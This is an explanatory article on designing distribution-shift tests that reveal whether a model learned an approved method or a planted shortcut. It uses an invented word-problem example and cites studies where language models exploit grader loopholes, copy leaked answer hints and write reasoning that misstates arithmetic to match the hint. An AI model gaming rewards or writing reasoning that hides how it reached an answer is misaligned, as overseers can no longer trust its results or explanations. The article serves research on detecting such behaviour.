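# Choosing distribution shifts that break a planted shortcut while preserving the approved method

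## What a planted-shortcut experiment is and what its shifted test must do

A planted-shortcut experiment tests how a machine-learning model arrives at its answers, which cannot be determined from its score alone. The experimenter takes an ordinary training task, such as a set of mathematics problems, and adds a feature that gives away the right answers. During training, the model can earn full marks either by solving the problems or by using this shortcut. The experimenter then tests the model on problems where the shortcut no longer works and looks at which answers it gives. Recent experiments of this kind mostly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can write out some reasoning before they answer.

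The *approved method* is the way of solving the task that people have endorsed in advance, stated precisely enough for someone to follow step by step. A *shortcut* is a way of earning the training reward that the approved method forbids and that works only because of a feature of the training setting. A shortcut's *cue* is the input feature it relies on. A *loophole* is a flaw in the grader or the environment that rewards work that does not solve the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a clear example of a loophole. Its task describes some eastbound and westbound trains and asks for a general rule, such as that trains with a red car go east. A grader that checks only whether the submission sorts the listed trains correctly will also pass a submission that just lists the eastbound ones by name.

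Researchers do not agree on what a shortcut is. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions in use: a feature that works well on data like the training data but fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the right answer is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes easily break. The first would be circular here, because if failing the shifted test defines a shortcut, the same test cannot be independent evidence that the model took one. Defining the shortcut against an approved method avoids this problem, but it requires someone to write the method down beforehand.

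### The running example

The following example is invented and will serve throughout. The items are word problems with five options, each under a reference number:

> Ref. 7304. A bakery bakes 6 trays of 14 rolls and sells 29 rolls. How many rolls are left?
> (1) 49 (2) 84 (3) 113 (4) 55 (5) 65

The approved method is to list the quantities (6 trays, 14 rolls per tray, 29 sold), write the equation (6 × 14 − 29), compute it (55) and choose the option that shows the result (option 4). In every training item, the last digit of the reference number equals the number of the correct option. The experimenter *planted* this link, meaning they added it deliberately. The digit is the cue, and the shortcut is to choose the option with that number. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, ran real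 experiments similar to this one, in which they disguised the correct answer as a question's ID number.

The *original test* uses held-out items drawn the same way as the training items, so the digit still reveals the answer. The *shifted test* changes the items or conditions so that the shortcut no longer works. The simplest shifted version of the bakery problem keeps every word and changes 7304 to 7302. The approved method still leads to option 4, but the shortcut now leads to option 2. A *conflict item* is a test item on which the approved method and the shortcut give different answers.

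### Reward for results and reward for reasoning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is the reward. A result reward depends on the final answer alone. If *a* is the model's answer and *y* the correct one, then

R(result) = 1 if *a* = *y*, and 0 otherwise.

A reasoning reward grades the written steps. For a solution with *T* steps it is the sum

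R(reasoning) = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T,

where each term grades one step in the light of the problem and the steps before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both formulas under their usual names, outcome reward and process reward, along with the trade between them. Result rewards are cheap wherever an automatic checker exists, but they carry no information about which step caused a success. Reasoning rewards give denser feedback, cost more to collect, and are easier to exploit if somebody specifies them badly.

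On the bakery item, using the equation and copying the digit both lead to option 4, so both earn a reward of 1. The same is true of every other training item, so the two routes have the same average reward however many items there are. If anything, the result reward favours copying the digit, because a model sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes but has little trouble copying a number.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training models on grade-school word problems and found that final answers revealed little about the reasoning behind them. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate people's written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among solutions with the right answer, human annotators found at least one faulty step in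 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's, though they disagreed enough that the size of this gap is uncertain. One of the first model's solutions stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still gave the correct number of face masks.

Newer experiments vary the grader or examine the reasoning more directly. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model on the same pipeline, changing only the grader. One grader checked submissions only on the listed trains, and submissions that passed without containing a real rule became more common from mid-training onwards. The other also tested each submission on the same trains with new names, and the rate of such passes stayed close to zero. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's written reasoning short at successive points and measured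 how much its answer depended on the missing part. After training with outcome rewards, that dependence had fallen on 19 of 40 tasks, although the training generally raised accuracy.

Reasoning reward separates the two routes better, but not completely. A response that only names option 4 loses the credit for the three missing steps. But a model could write a correct list, equation and result, and then pick its option by the digit. On training items, the last step would look right and the model would get full reward. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in models trained to judge which of two responses is better. With result reward alone, the models learned to pick the right winner while their stated reasons drifted away from those of human experts. With reward for the reasons alone, their verdicts stopped agreeing with their own reasons.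 The researchers then multiplied the two rewards together, so that a judgement received no reward unless the verdict and at least some of the reasons were right.

Planted-shortcut experiments bear on a claim about generalisation, meaning behaviour on inputs unlike the training ones. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research organisation, argues that people should be able to trust AI systems for the same reason engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, which was that they understood its plan and its parts. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) applies the idea to language models, arguing that rewarding steps encourages a "human-approved process", whereas rewarding results may reward some other process. If that is right, anyone can predict how a *reasoning-rewarded model* (one trained with reward for steps that follow the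 approved method) will answer a new item by carrying out the approved method. A *result-rewarded model* (one trained with reward for the final answer only) may instead have learned to use a digit in the reference number, in which case its answers are easy to predict only for someone who knows about that digit.

Ordinary word problems provide little direct evidence for the claim. Uesato and colleagues also tested their models on problems from a different dataset, where the error rates all fell between 60% and 70%, with no noticeable pattern by type of training. That counts against a large general advantage for training on reasoning. But the experiment contained no known shortcut, and the researchers remark that in mathematics wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The two kinds of training therefore had little opportunity to produce different results, and a planted shortcut creates that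 opportunity.

### Three requirements for the shifted test

Write *m*(*x*) for the answer that the approved method gives on item *x*, *s*(*x*) for the answer that the shortcut gives, and *y* for the correct answer. To show which route a model took, a shifted test has to meet three conditions:

1. *m*(*x*) = *y* on every shifted item. The approved method still gives the right answer.
2. *s*(*x*) ≠ *y* on every shifted item. The shortcut gives a wrong answer, and the experimenter knows which one.
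3. A(shifted) = A(original), where A is the accuracy of a model that follows the approved method, slips included.

Any item that meets the first two conditions is a conflict item. A conflict item need not meet both, because if the answer key is faulty, the two routes can disagree while the shortcut matches the key. The third condition is separate from the first because *m*(*x*) is the answer that flawless execution would give, and models make mistakes. Changing only 7304 to 7302 comes about as near to meeting all three conditions as an experimenter could hope, because a model that follows the approved method does not need the reference number.

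A careless shift can break the approved method along with the shortcut. Suppose the experimenter alters the reference numbers with a script that changes the last digit of every number above the options, including the quantities in the problem. The bakery now bakes 3 trays of 17 rolls and sells 25. The reasoning-rewarded model lists the quantities, writes the equation and gets 26, which is not among the options. If it guesses, it will match the old answer key one time in five. The result-rewarded model follows the altered digit in the reference number and is also wrong. Both scores fall sharply, and the experimenter concludes that rewarding the reasoning did little to free the model from the shortcut. The test can't support that conclusion because it fails the first requirement, since correct reasoning no longer leads to the answer in the key.

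A test that fails the second requirement makes a model that relies on the shortcut look better than it is. For example, the new problems might be about orchards and railways instead of bakeries, but numbered with the same software as before. The last digit still indicates the correct option, so both models score close to 100%. Because the new problems look like a hard test of generalisation, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the result-rewarded model has learned to solve word problems and that the choice of reward makes no difference.

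Something similar has happened with a real dataset whose shortcuts were unintended. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) examines training in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. On a dataset that contains shortcuts, a model trained by reinforcement without written reasoning scored 96.1%, one trained by imitation 95.8%, and one trained by reinforcement with written reasoning 94.3%. On datasets without shortcuts, the order was reversed. Differences of a point or two are weak evidence for any ranking, but another result is stronger evidence. Training on the data with shortcuts raised a smaller model's score from 49.5% to over 93% on a test of the same kind, while its score on a separate theory-of-mind benchmark fell from 38.5% to below 33%.

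Experimenters usually violate the third requirement while trying to improve the test. For example, an experimenter mismatches the digits correctly, but also writes longer problems so that no model can succeed by remembering old ones. The bakery item takes two arithmetic operations, and the new items take ten. Suppose a model follows the approved method faithfully but makes an error on 3% of operations, where errors are independent and any error spoils the answer. It gets 0.97², or about 94%, of the original items right, and 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, of the shifted ones. An experimenter who attributes this whole 20-point drop to the digit will wrongly report that the model had been relying on it for a fifth of the items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes the general form of this mistake, in which a score mixes the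 skill of interest with whatever else the items require. It found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required specific answer formats, which can themselves be hard for models.

### What planting does and does not secure

Older work on shortcuts shows why planting one is useful. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. A network can solve it by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by where the object sits in the picture. All three rules pass any test drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and a standard network learned location. A shifted test with randomised sizes would break a pixel-counting rule but not a location rule, so an experimenter who suspected pixel counting would see a high score and credit the network with recognising shapes.

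An experimenter who planted the shortcut knows the function *s* exactly, so they can compute *s*(*x*) for every item with a few lines of code and check the second requirement before testing any model. Knowing *s* doesn't help with the other two requirements. The faulty script and the ten-operation problems both went wrong even though the shortcut was known exactly. Planting a shortcut also doesn't ensure that a model will learn it.

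Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found that models learned some planted shortcuts much more strongly than others. They trained language models that could search the web or run Python code, using 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics questions, for which code is useful. In each run, they added an irrelevant tag to either the factual or the mathematics questions. After training with a tag resembling a web-index entry on the factual questions, the model searched on 40.1% of grade-school mathematics problems with the tag and 0.9% without it, although search is no use for these problems. Tags resembling code, added to the mathematics questions, had almost no effect. Two of the three changed needless Python use on factual questions by less than a percentage point, and the third changed it by little more than it did in a model never trained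 with the tag. The researchers connect the difference to how much the models had learned, since they improved steadily on the factual questions and hardly at all on the mathematics.

If the code-like tags had been the whole experiment, a good result on the shifted test would have shown only that the model had no shortcut for the shift to break. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by first training a model without the planted answer. They then train a second model with the planted answer until its reward exceeds the first model's, which they take as a sign that it has found the planted answer and is using it.

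## How far the shortcut's link to the right answer must change

A shifted test with a wrong digit in every reference number breaks the shortcut on every item, but many shifts are milder and only make the cue less reliable than it was in training. Whether a partial change is enough depends on how reliable the approved method is. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out the exact thresholds for a very simple task. ("OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", the usual term for data unlike the training data.)

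### A task with two signals

In Li's task, each item is labeled −1 or +1 with equal probability. The learner sees two signals, which also take the values −1 and +1. The stable signal represents the approved method and is equally reliable in every setting. The shortcut signal's reliability varies between settings. The two signals' errors are independent.

Li measures reliability by each signal's correlation with the label, written γ for the stable signal and ρ for the shortcut. A correlation of 1 means that the signal is always right, 0 that it is unrelated to the label, and −1 that it is always wrong. A signal that is right with probability *p* has a correlation of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Turning this around gives

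P(stable signal is right) = (1 + γ)/2

P(shortcut signal is right) = (1 + ρ)/2.

A learner that always repeats the stable signal therefore has an error rate of (1 − γ)/2, and one that always repeats the shortcut signal has an error rate of (1 − ρ)/2. In training, the shortcut rule makes fewer errors exactly when ρ(train) > γ. On a test, the difference between the rules is

error(shortcut) − error(stable) = (γ − ρ(test))/2.

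The shortcut rule is thus worse than the stable rule only if ρ(test) < γ, and worse than a coin toss only if ρ(test) < 0.

Li's main example sets γ = 0.55 and ρ(train) = 0.80, then tries two different tests. The formulas give these accuracies:

| Setting | ρ | Stable rule | Shortcut rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.80 | 77.5% | 90% |
| Test with a weakened cue | 0.70 | 77.5% | 85% |
| Test with a reversed cue | −0.30 | 77.5% | 35% |

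An experimenter who used only the weakened cue would see the shortcut rule beat the stable rule by 7.5 points, and might conclude that the model using the shortcut had learned the task better. The only sign of the shortcut would be the fall from 90% to 85%. With 200 items in each test, that is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance or to slightly harder items. The fall to 35% is far too large to be due to chance, and difficulty alone can't explain it, because a model that guessed on every item would still get about half of them right.

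These formulas compare two fixed rules, but Li proves that the training threshold also holds for a learner that can combine the signals. The learner is ridge-logistic regression, a standard method that adds up the signals with learned weights and penalizes large weights. Once ρ(train) exceeds γ, its answer equals the shortcut signal on every input. The weights affect the answer only when the two signals disagree. In Li's example they disagree on 28% of training items, and the shortcut is right on 72% of those. The learner therefore follows the shortcut in every disagreement, and the stable signal never affects the answer, even though it is right more than three-quarters of the time.

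With little training data, a learner may pick the stable rule by chance. If a learner picks whichever of the two rules does better on *n* training items, Li shows that it picks the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−*n*Δ²/8), where Δ = ρ(train) − γ. For Δ = 0.25, this lower bound is 99% with 600 items but only 54% with 100. A learner that picked the stable rule by chance would pass any shifted test, however severe, so its success would be weak evidence about the training method.

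*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found similar effects in richer data, using clinical datasets with artificial correlations. When the correlation was extreme, models trained the ordinary way relied on it completely and scored below chance once it was reversed. Methods designed to cope with such shifts improved results significantly only in these extreme cases, and even then they did poorly compared with ordinary training on data without the artificial correlation.

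*Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports results on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colours. Colour and label are linked in the same direction in two groups of images, labelled +90% and +80%, and in the opposite direction in a third, labelled −90%. Several standard algorithms scored well on the first two groups and poorly on the third, so testing only on the +80% group would not have revealed the problem. Adding a +70% group to the data left a large gap between the worst and the typical result, whereas adding a −80% group narrowed it considerably. Li's model may explain this difference, because the average of ρ over all the training groups is what matters in that model, and a reversed group lowers this average.

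### When the approved method is perfect

The approved method for the bakery problem is always right if the model makes no slips. This corresponds to γ = 1, where no shortcut can be more accurate than the method. Li treats this case separately, with a shortcut that is right on most training items but not all. Training still gives the shortcut some weight, because it usually agrees with the label and so makes the learner more confident on most items. But the stable signal always gets more weight, so it decides the answer whenever the two disagree. The learner then makes no errors on any test. If the shortcut is reversed so that it is always wrong, the learner is less confident but still answers correctly.

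A model can therefore pick up a planted cue without the cue ever affecting its score. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar structure. Its 400 training examples contain one feature that always indicates the label and another whose correlation with the label is −0.8. In the test set, the second feature's correlation is about +0.6. The experiment tests whether interpretability methods can distinguish the features a model relies on from those that merely correlate with its outputs. The reversal would not lower the accuracy of a learner like Li's, because it would base every answer on the perfect feature.

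In the running example, the cue is perfect in training as well. Li's theorem excludes this case, but the same equations cover it. Because the signals agree on every training item, the learner gives them equal weight. On a conflict item they cancel out, so something other than accuracy has to determine the answer.

In a learner of this kind, the size of a signal can determine which rule the learner follows. Suppose that the shortcut signal takes the values −2 and +2 instead of −1 and +1. Training penalizes large weights, and the larger signal needs less weight to reach the same score. It therefore contributes four times as much as the stable signal, and the learner follows the shortcut on every conflict item, although both rules were perfect in training. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) finds a related effect, in which a smaller shortcut feature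 causes a similar degree of failure only when the training examples that contradict it are rarer.

For a language model, the closest counterpart to size is probably ease. Copying a digit takes one step, while the approved method takes four. In the toy task of Geirhos and colleagues, the network sorted stars and moons by location but could have used shape just as well. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, report that shortcut features tend to overshadow more complex ones, and that larger datasets do not fix this and may make it worse.

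In practice a model also makes mistakes when it uses the approved method, so the shortcut has an advantage in accuracy too. With errors on 3% of operations, as before, the model scores about 94% by the approved method and nearly 100% by copying the digit. The thresholds therefore depend on the accuracy the model actually achieves with the method, including its mistakes.

### From two labels to five options

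The thresholds must be converted for the running example, which has five options. Let *q* be the share of shifted items on which the last digit still points to the right option. A model that always copies the digit scores *q*. It scores below a model using the approved method when *q* is under 94%, and below chance when *q* is under 20%. Random digits from 1 to 5 would put *q* at about 20%, so the copying model would score about the same as one that guesses. The second requirement for a shifted test is met only when *q* is 0. Putting a wrong digit on every item achieves this and maximizes the gap between the copying model's score and that of the model using the approved method.

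The comparison assumes that a model uses the same method on every item. Li's learner has to, because it is linear and receives only two signals. A language model might use the approved method on easy problems and copy the digit only on hard ones. If it could solve half of the hard problems by the approved method, copying a digit that was right on 80% of them would still improve its score, even though 80% is well below its 94% on the easy problems. An experimenter using a single threshold for the whole test would miss this.

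Li also acknowledges that the labels are binary, that the two signals err independently, and that the simulations check the formulas and are not evidence about real benchmarks. Independence is a strong assumption for word problems, where an unusual item might both confuse the model and carry an unusual reference number. The numerical thresholds are therefore no guide to how a language model will behave after reinforcement learning. But the arithmetic for a consistently applied rule doesn't depend on how a model learned it, and it is enough to show that a test with *q* at 95% would favour the shortcut.

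### Accuracy on the line

The same arithmetic helps explain a long-standing puzzle about benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare models. When researchers train many models on one dataset and plot their accuracy on the original test against their accuracy on a shifted one, the points often lie close to a rising line, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Many took this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a model that gained on the original test by using a shortcut should lose on the shifted one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) quotes an earlier large study that saw no such trade-off.

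Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) explain the pattern differently in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, arguing that many popular benchmarks do not change the shortcuts enough to make them harmful. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, calls a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the shifted data. It gives the example of a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A test at another hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes would not reveal the problem.

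A related paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that for a shift to be informative, the non-causal correlation must either reverse or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that the cue must become much fainter relative to random variation. In Li's simpler task, a reversal corresponds to ρ(test) < 0, and a sufficient reduction to ρ(test) < γ. Both papers conclude that a benchmark that meets this condition should not show a strong positive correlation between original and shifted accuracy.

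Li's numbers show why. Imagine a group of models that each use the shortcut on a random share *k* of items and the stable signal on the rest. Their accuracies, in per cent, are

original test: 77.5 + 12.5*k*

weakened cue: 77.5 + 7.5*k*

reversed cue: 77.5 − 42.5*k*.

A model with *k* = 0.2 scores 80% on the original test, and one with *k* = 0.8 scores 87.5%. Weakening the cue lowers these scores to 79% and 83.5%, so the model that uses the shortcut more is still ahead, and plotting the new scores against the original ones gives a rising line. Reversing the cue instead lowers the original scores to 69% and 43.5%, and the line slopes downwards.

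A rising line is still a warning sign, not proof of a bad test. Models also differ in how well they carry out the approved method, and greater skill raises both scores. If models varied widely in skill but only slightly in their use of the shortcut, the line could rise even on a test where the shortcut always failed. A falling line does not prove that models use a shortcut either, since Sanyal and colleagues show that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the line fall. Teney and colleagues add that researchers can easily overlook falling lines, and they caution against the common practice of choosing models by their accuracy on the original test.

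Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most of the leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line. This could explain why ordinary training often does as well on these benchmarks as methods built to avoid shortcuts. If the shortcut still works on the shifted data, a method that discards it loses accuracy without any benefit. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers recommend prioritizing benchmarks without accuracy on the line and warn against averaging results across datasets.

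The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared benchmarks that measure how well training methods reduce reliance on shortcuts. The methods' scores on two of them, Waterbirds and NICO++, were negatively correlated. Average scores were very different (78.4% and 37.8%, respectively), but the methods' scores were about equally spread out on both, so the disagreement was not caused by one benchmark being too easy to distinguish the methods.

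### Reversals hidden in an average

A test can also look uninformative because it mixes items on which the shortcut fails with items on which it works. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such mixtures in existing benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted items each model got right. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then searched for a subset of a given size on which models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse. They measured the final correlation between the two accuracies on models not used in the selection, so that the result would not just reflect the quirks of particular models.

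They found large subsets of this kind in several datasets. In one set of wildlife photographs, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.89 over all the shifted items but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, about 16% of the total. For chest X-rays, it was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77%. In a set of object pictures in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the items. Jarvis, in *Why It's Critical to Move Beyond Overly Aggregated Machine-Learning Metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data.

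Two comparisons make it less likely that these items are just hard. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was close to zero on the items that models most often got wrong. The researchers also selected the images that differed most from the training images, as measured by a separate vision model. The correlation on these images was often positive, and sometimes stronger than on random subsets. An item's unfamiliar appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether a shortcut fails on it, so moving the word problems from bakeries to orchards would accomplish little.

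The evidence that shortcuts cause the reversals is still indirect. The search finds items with a certain pattern of errors, but it does not identify a cue. For the X-rays, the researchers could compare the subset with medical records, and one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). This modest difference does not show what the models relied on. When the researchers left whole families of model designs out of the selection, the negative correlations weakened but did not disappear.

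An experimenter who planted the cue can find the items that reveal the shortcut without training thousands of models, by comparing the last digit of each reference number with the answer key. This works even when overall scores on the test barely separate the shortcut from the approved method. Suppose the digit is wrong on only 50 of 1,000 shifted word problems. A model that always copies the digit gets 950 right, and a model that uses the approved method but makes the usual mistakes gets about 940. On the 50 items with a wrong digit, the first model gets none right and the second gets about 47.

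## Ways to disable a shortcut in the input or in the grader

An experimenter could disable the shortcut in the word problems by giving every reference number a wrong last digit, removing the number, masking its last digit or drawing that digit at random. All of these edits stop a model from earning full marks by copying, but they measure different things.

Three imaginary models make the difference easier to see. The *solver* always uses the approved method and scores about 94%, because it sometimes slips. The *copier* always copies the digit and cannot solve the problems at all. The *switcher* copies the digit when there is one, but solves problems as well as the solver when there isn't. Their scores would be:

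| Last digit of the reference number | Solver | Copier | Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (original test) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Removed or masked | 94% | about 20% | 94% |
| Random, from 1 to 5 | 94% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Always wrong | 94% | 0% | 0% |

Removing or masking the digit makes the switcher look exactly like the solver, because these edits measure what a model can do without the cue. Replacing the digit with a random or wrong one measures what the model does when a cue is present. The table also assumes that the edits have no harmful side effects, which is often false.

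### Removing the cue

To remove the cue, the experimenter deletes only the line "Ref. 7304" from the bakery problem. The copier then has nothing to copy, and its score depends on what it falls back on. It scores 20% if it guesses evenly among the five options, but it might choose option 1 every time or take a digit from elsewhere in the problem. Because the shortcut no longer gives any particular answer, removal does not fully meet the second requirement for a shifted test, which is that the experimenter knows which wrong answer to expect.

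A low score after removal shows that the model cannot do these items without the reference number. It is weaker evidence that the model had been copying the digit, because every training item began with a reference number and the unfamiliar format may itself cause errors.

Experimenters can make a missing cue less unfamiliar to the model by leaving it out of some training items. In one version of their experiment with disguised answers, Wang and colleagues gave hints on only about 25% of the training problems, all of them from an olympiad collection. But this also encourages the model to switch between solving and copying, since it has to solve the problems without hints to earn reward and can copy the answers to the others. The researchers report that the model learned to exploit the hint where there was one, which a test that only removed the hints could easily miss.

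Zhang and colleagues classify a response as shortcut reasoning if the model answers correctly with the hint and incorrectly after the hint is removed. The switcher's responses would rarely count, because it would usually answer correctly both times, even though it copied its first answer. The definition identifies the items on which a model needed the hint, which can be far fewer than those on which it used the hint.

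### Masking the cue

A mask keeps the layout and hides only the informative part, for example by changing "Ref. 7304" to "Ref. 730#". The copier should again score about 20%, and a low score again shows that the model needs the digit. The masked item looks more like a training item than it would with the whole line removed, although the "#" does not appear in training items. A badly chosen mask can even act as a cue. If the experimenter replaces every last digit with a 1, the copier will choose option 1 on every item.

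The results of masking can be hard to interpret, as an experiment on images shows. In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) trained networks to recognise eight broad categories of photographs and then four new ones. In two of the new categories, every image had a magenta square, 4 pixels by 4, in its top-left corner. At test time, the researchers painted a black square over the magenta one.

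If a network relied on the magenta square, masking it should have lowered accuracy. Accuracy on the two marked categories fell from 62.8% to 60.8% for a network trained only on the second task, but this drop is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (3.3 points with the mask). Accuracy rose for all five methods that trained on both tasks, from about 60% to between 68% and 70% for four of them and from 38.1% to 50.2% for the fifth. Gu and Shi conclude that the square had distracted these networks. The square was also a weak cue, because it marked both categories and so could not help a network tell them apart.

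The black square makes even this conclusion uncertain. It sits exactly where the magenta one was, so a network that had learned to react to something odd in that corner could still do so. Gu and Shi recommend several controls for cases in which the cue is unknown, and these would be useful here too. The experimenter can put the same mask on images from categories that never had the patch, put masks of equal size in random places, vary the mask's colour, or fill the area with plausible surroundings. A similar control for the word problems is to mask a digit that carries no information, as in "Ref. 7#04", and leave the last digit visible. If accuracy still falls, the mask symbol itself is lowering it.

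Masking also requires a cue that is separate from the rest of the input. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. One of the training methods they compared also showed the network each garment alone on a plain background. When the cue was randomised, this method raised accuracy most clearly for the squares and for backgrounds closely linked to the label. It helped less with the tint, which changes the garment's own pixels, so removing the background does not remove it.

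Even when a cut is possible, its outline can reveal what was removed. Another of their methods trained the network to make uncertain predictions when the garment was missing. A shirt-shaped hole would still have indicated a shirt, so the researchers covered the garment with a circle large enough to hide its outline.

The reference number in the word problems is as easy to separate as the coloured square. A cue in the wording would be harder to separate, like the tint. For example, if the stories with option 1 as the answer all used short sentences, the experimenter could remove the cue only by rewriting the stories, which might make them harder or easier to understand.

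### Randomising the cue

Randomising the last digit of each reference number avoids both the gap and the mask. The experimenter draws the digit from 1 to 5 with equal probability, independently of the answer key. Each number still looks like one from training, and the only change is that its last digit no longer predicts the right option. The copier scores 20%, and this score does not depend on a fallback because the digit still points to an option on every item.

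If the experimenter drew digits from 0 to 9, half of the items would have a last digit that matches no option. On these items the copier would have nothing to follow, as if the cue were missing, and the digits would also be new to it in that position.

Because guessing gives the same score, the experimenter has to check which options the model chose. The shortcut rate, covered in a later section, measures this. The main side effect of randomising is that some digits are right by chance. In a test of 1,000 items, about 200 digits would still point to the correct option, and on those items copying and solving give the same answer.

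Dembinsky and colleagues used random reassignment as their main test. In training, the cue matched the label on 50%, 80% or 95% of images. One test set kept the training match rate, while in another the cue matched the label on only 10% of images, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. As the training match rate increased, the accuracy of ordinary networks rose on the first set and fell on the second, most steeply for the coloured squares and the tint. Both sets contained the same kinds of garments, backgrounds and cues in different combinations, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the fall.

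The researchers also tested networks on the cue alone, against a plain background, and on the garment alone. Networks trained with coloured squares did better on the squares alone than on the garments alone at every strength of the link. Testing the two separately shows more directly what information a network has learned to use, but not which it would follow if the square and the garment pointed to different classes. It also requires images unlike any in ordinary training.

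### Making the cue point to a wrong answer

If every last digit points to a wrong option, the copier scores 0%. Guessing cannot explain a score that low, so something must be leading the model away from the right options, most likely the digit. The edit also keeps the reference number in its usual form, so the item looks familiar.

Wang and colleagues used wrong hints in their experiments with language models. They kept only hard mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection, with 24,379 for training and 1,498 for validation and analysis. They put the disguised answer in front of each problem. For example, a question about the triangles formed by the corners of a cube began with "24." because its answer is 24. The instructions asked the models to solve the problems themselves without cheating, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

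Like Zhang and colleagues, the researchers counted a model as exploiting the leak only once it earned more reward than a model trained without hints. In a variant, they made the hint harder to use by writing it as a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Models took longer to exploit these hints, but their reward eventually came close to the maximum even when the calculation had three steps.

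Wang and colleagues tested which responses depended on the leak by replacing the right hint with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. They call this "a stricter test than simply removing the hint" but do not explain why. It may be stricter because it catches models like the switcher, which copy a hint even when they could solve the problem. Such a model passes if the hint is removed, but copies the wrong answer and fails if the hint is wrong. A wrong hint also catches every model that a missing hint would catch, provided the model copies consistently.

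The choice of test made little difference for the 3-billion-parameter model that the researchers plot as an example. The model had learned to copy the hint and did badly whether they removed or replaced it. The problems were hard for a model of this size, so it probably had little ability to solve them without the hint. The stricter test matters more when the model is capable and the problems are easy, as grade-school word problems are for most current models.

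Reading the model's written reasoning would not have been a reliable substitute for editing the hint. One problem asks how many ways seven books can be arranged on a shelf under certain conditions, and the hint before it gave the correct answer, 48. The model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, although the product is 96. On the cube problem, it reached a different number and switched to the hinted 24 at the end, as if it had noticed a mistake. Without the hint, a response to the cube problem ended with the wrong answer, 48, and made no such correction.

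A model that fails when given a wrong hint may have ignored the hint and made an ordinary mistake, which happens often on hard problems. Comparing the wrong answer with the hint usually shows whether the model copied it. In a programming version of the experiment, the researchers gave a model the solution to a different task. The model wrote a sensible plan for its own task, then submitted a program for the other one. On an open-ended mathematics problem, a model is unlikely to match a wrong hint by chance, but a guess among five options will match a wrong digit 20% of the time.

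Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the choice of wrong answer needs some care. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares six kinds of misleading hint, including a supposed expert's opinion and a leaked answer key. For each question, all six point to the same wrong answer, so a difference between them cannot be due to one kind pointing to more plausible answers. One kind reorders the options so that the wrong answer it points to always comes first. This also moves the correct answer, which the other hints leave in place, so the comparison with this kind is less clean.

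### When a misleading cue becomes a new one

A wrong cue can still carry information about the right answer. Suppose the experimenter always sets the cue to the digit one above the correct option, wrapping from 5 to 1. A model that copies the cue scores 0%, but the cue still fully determines the answer, as it did in training. A model that discovered the new rule could score 100% without reading the problems.

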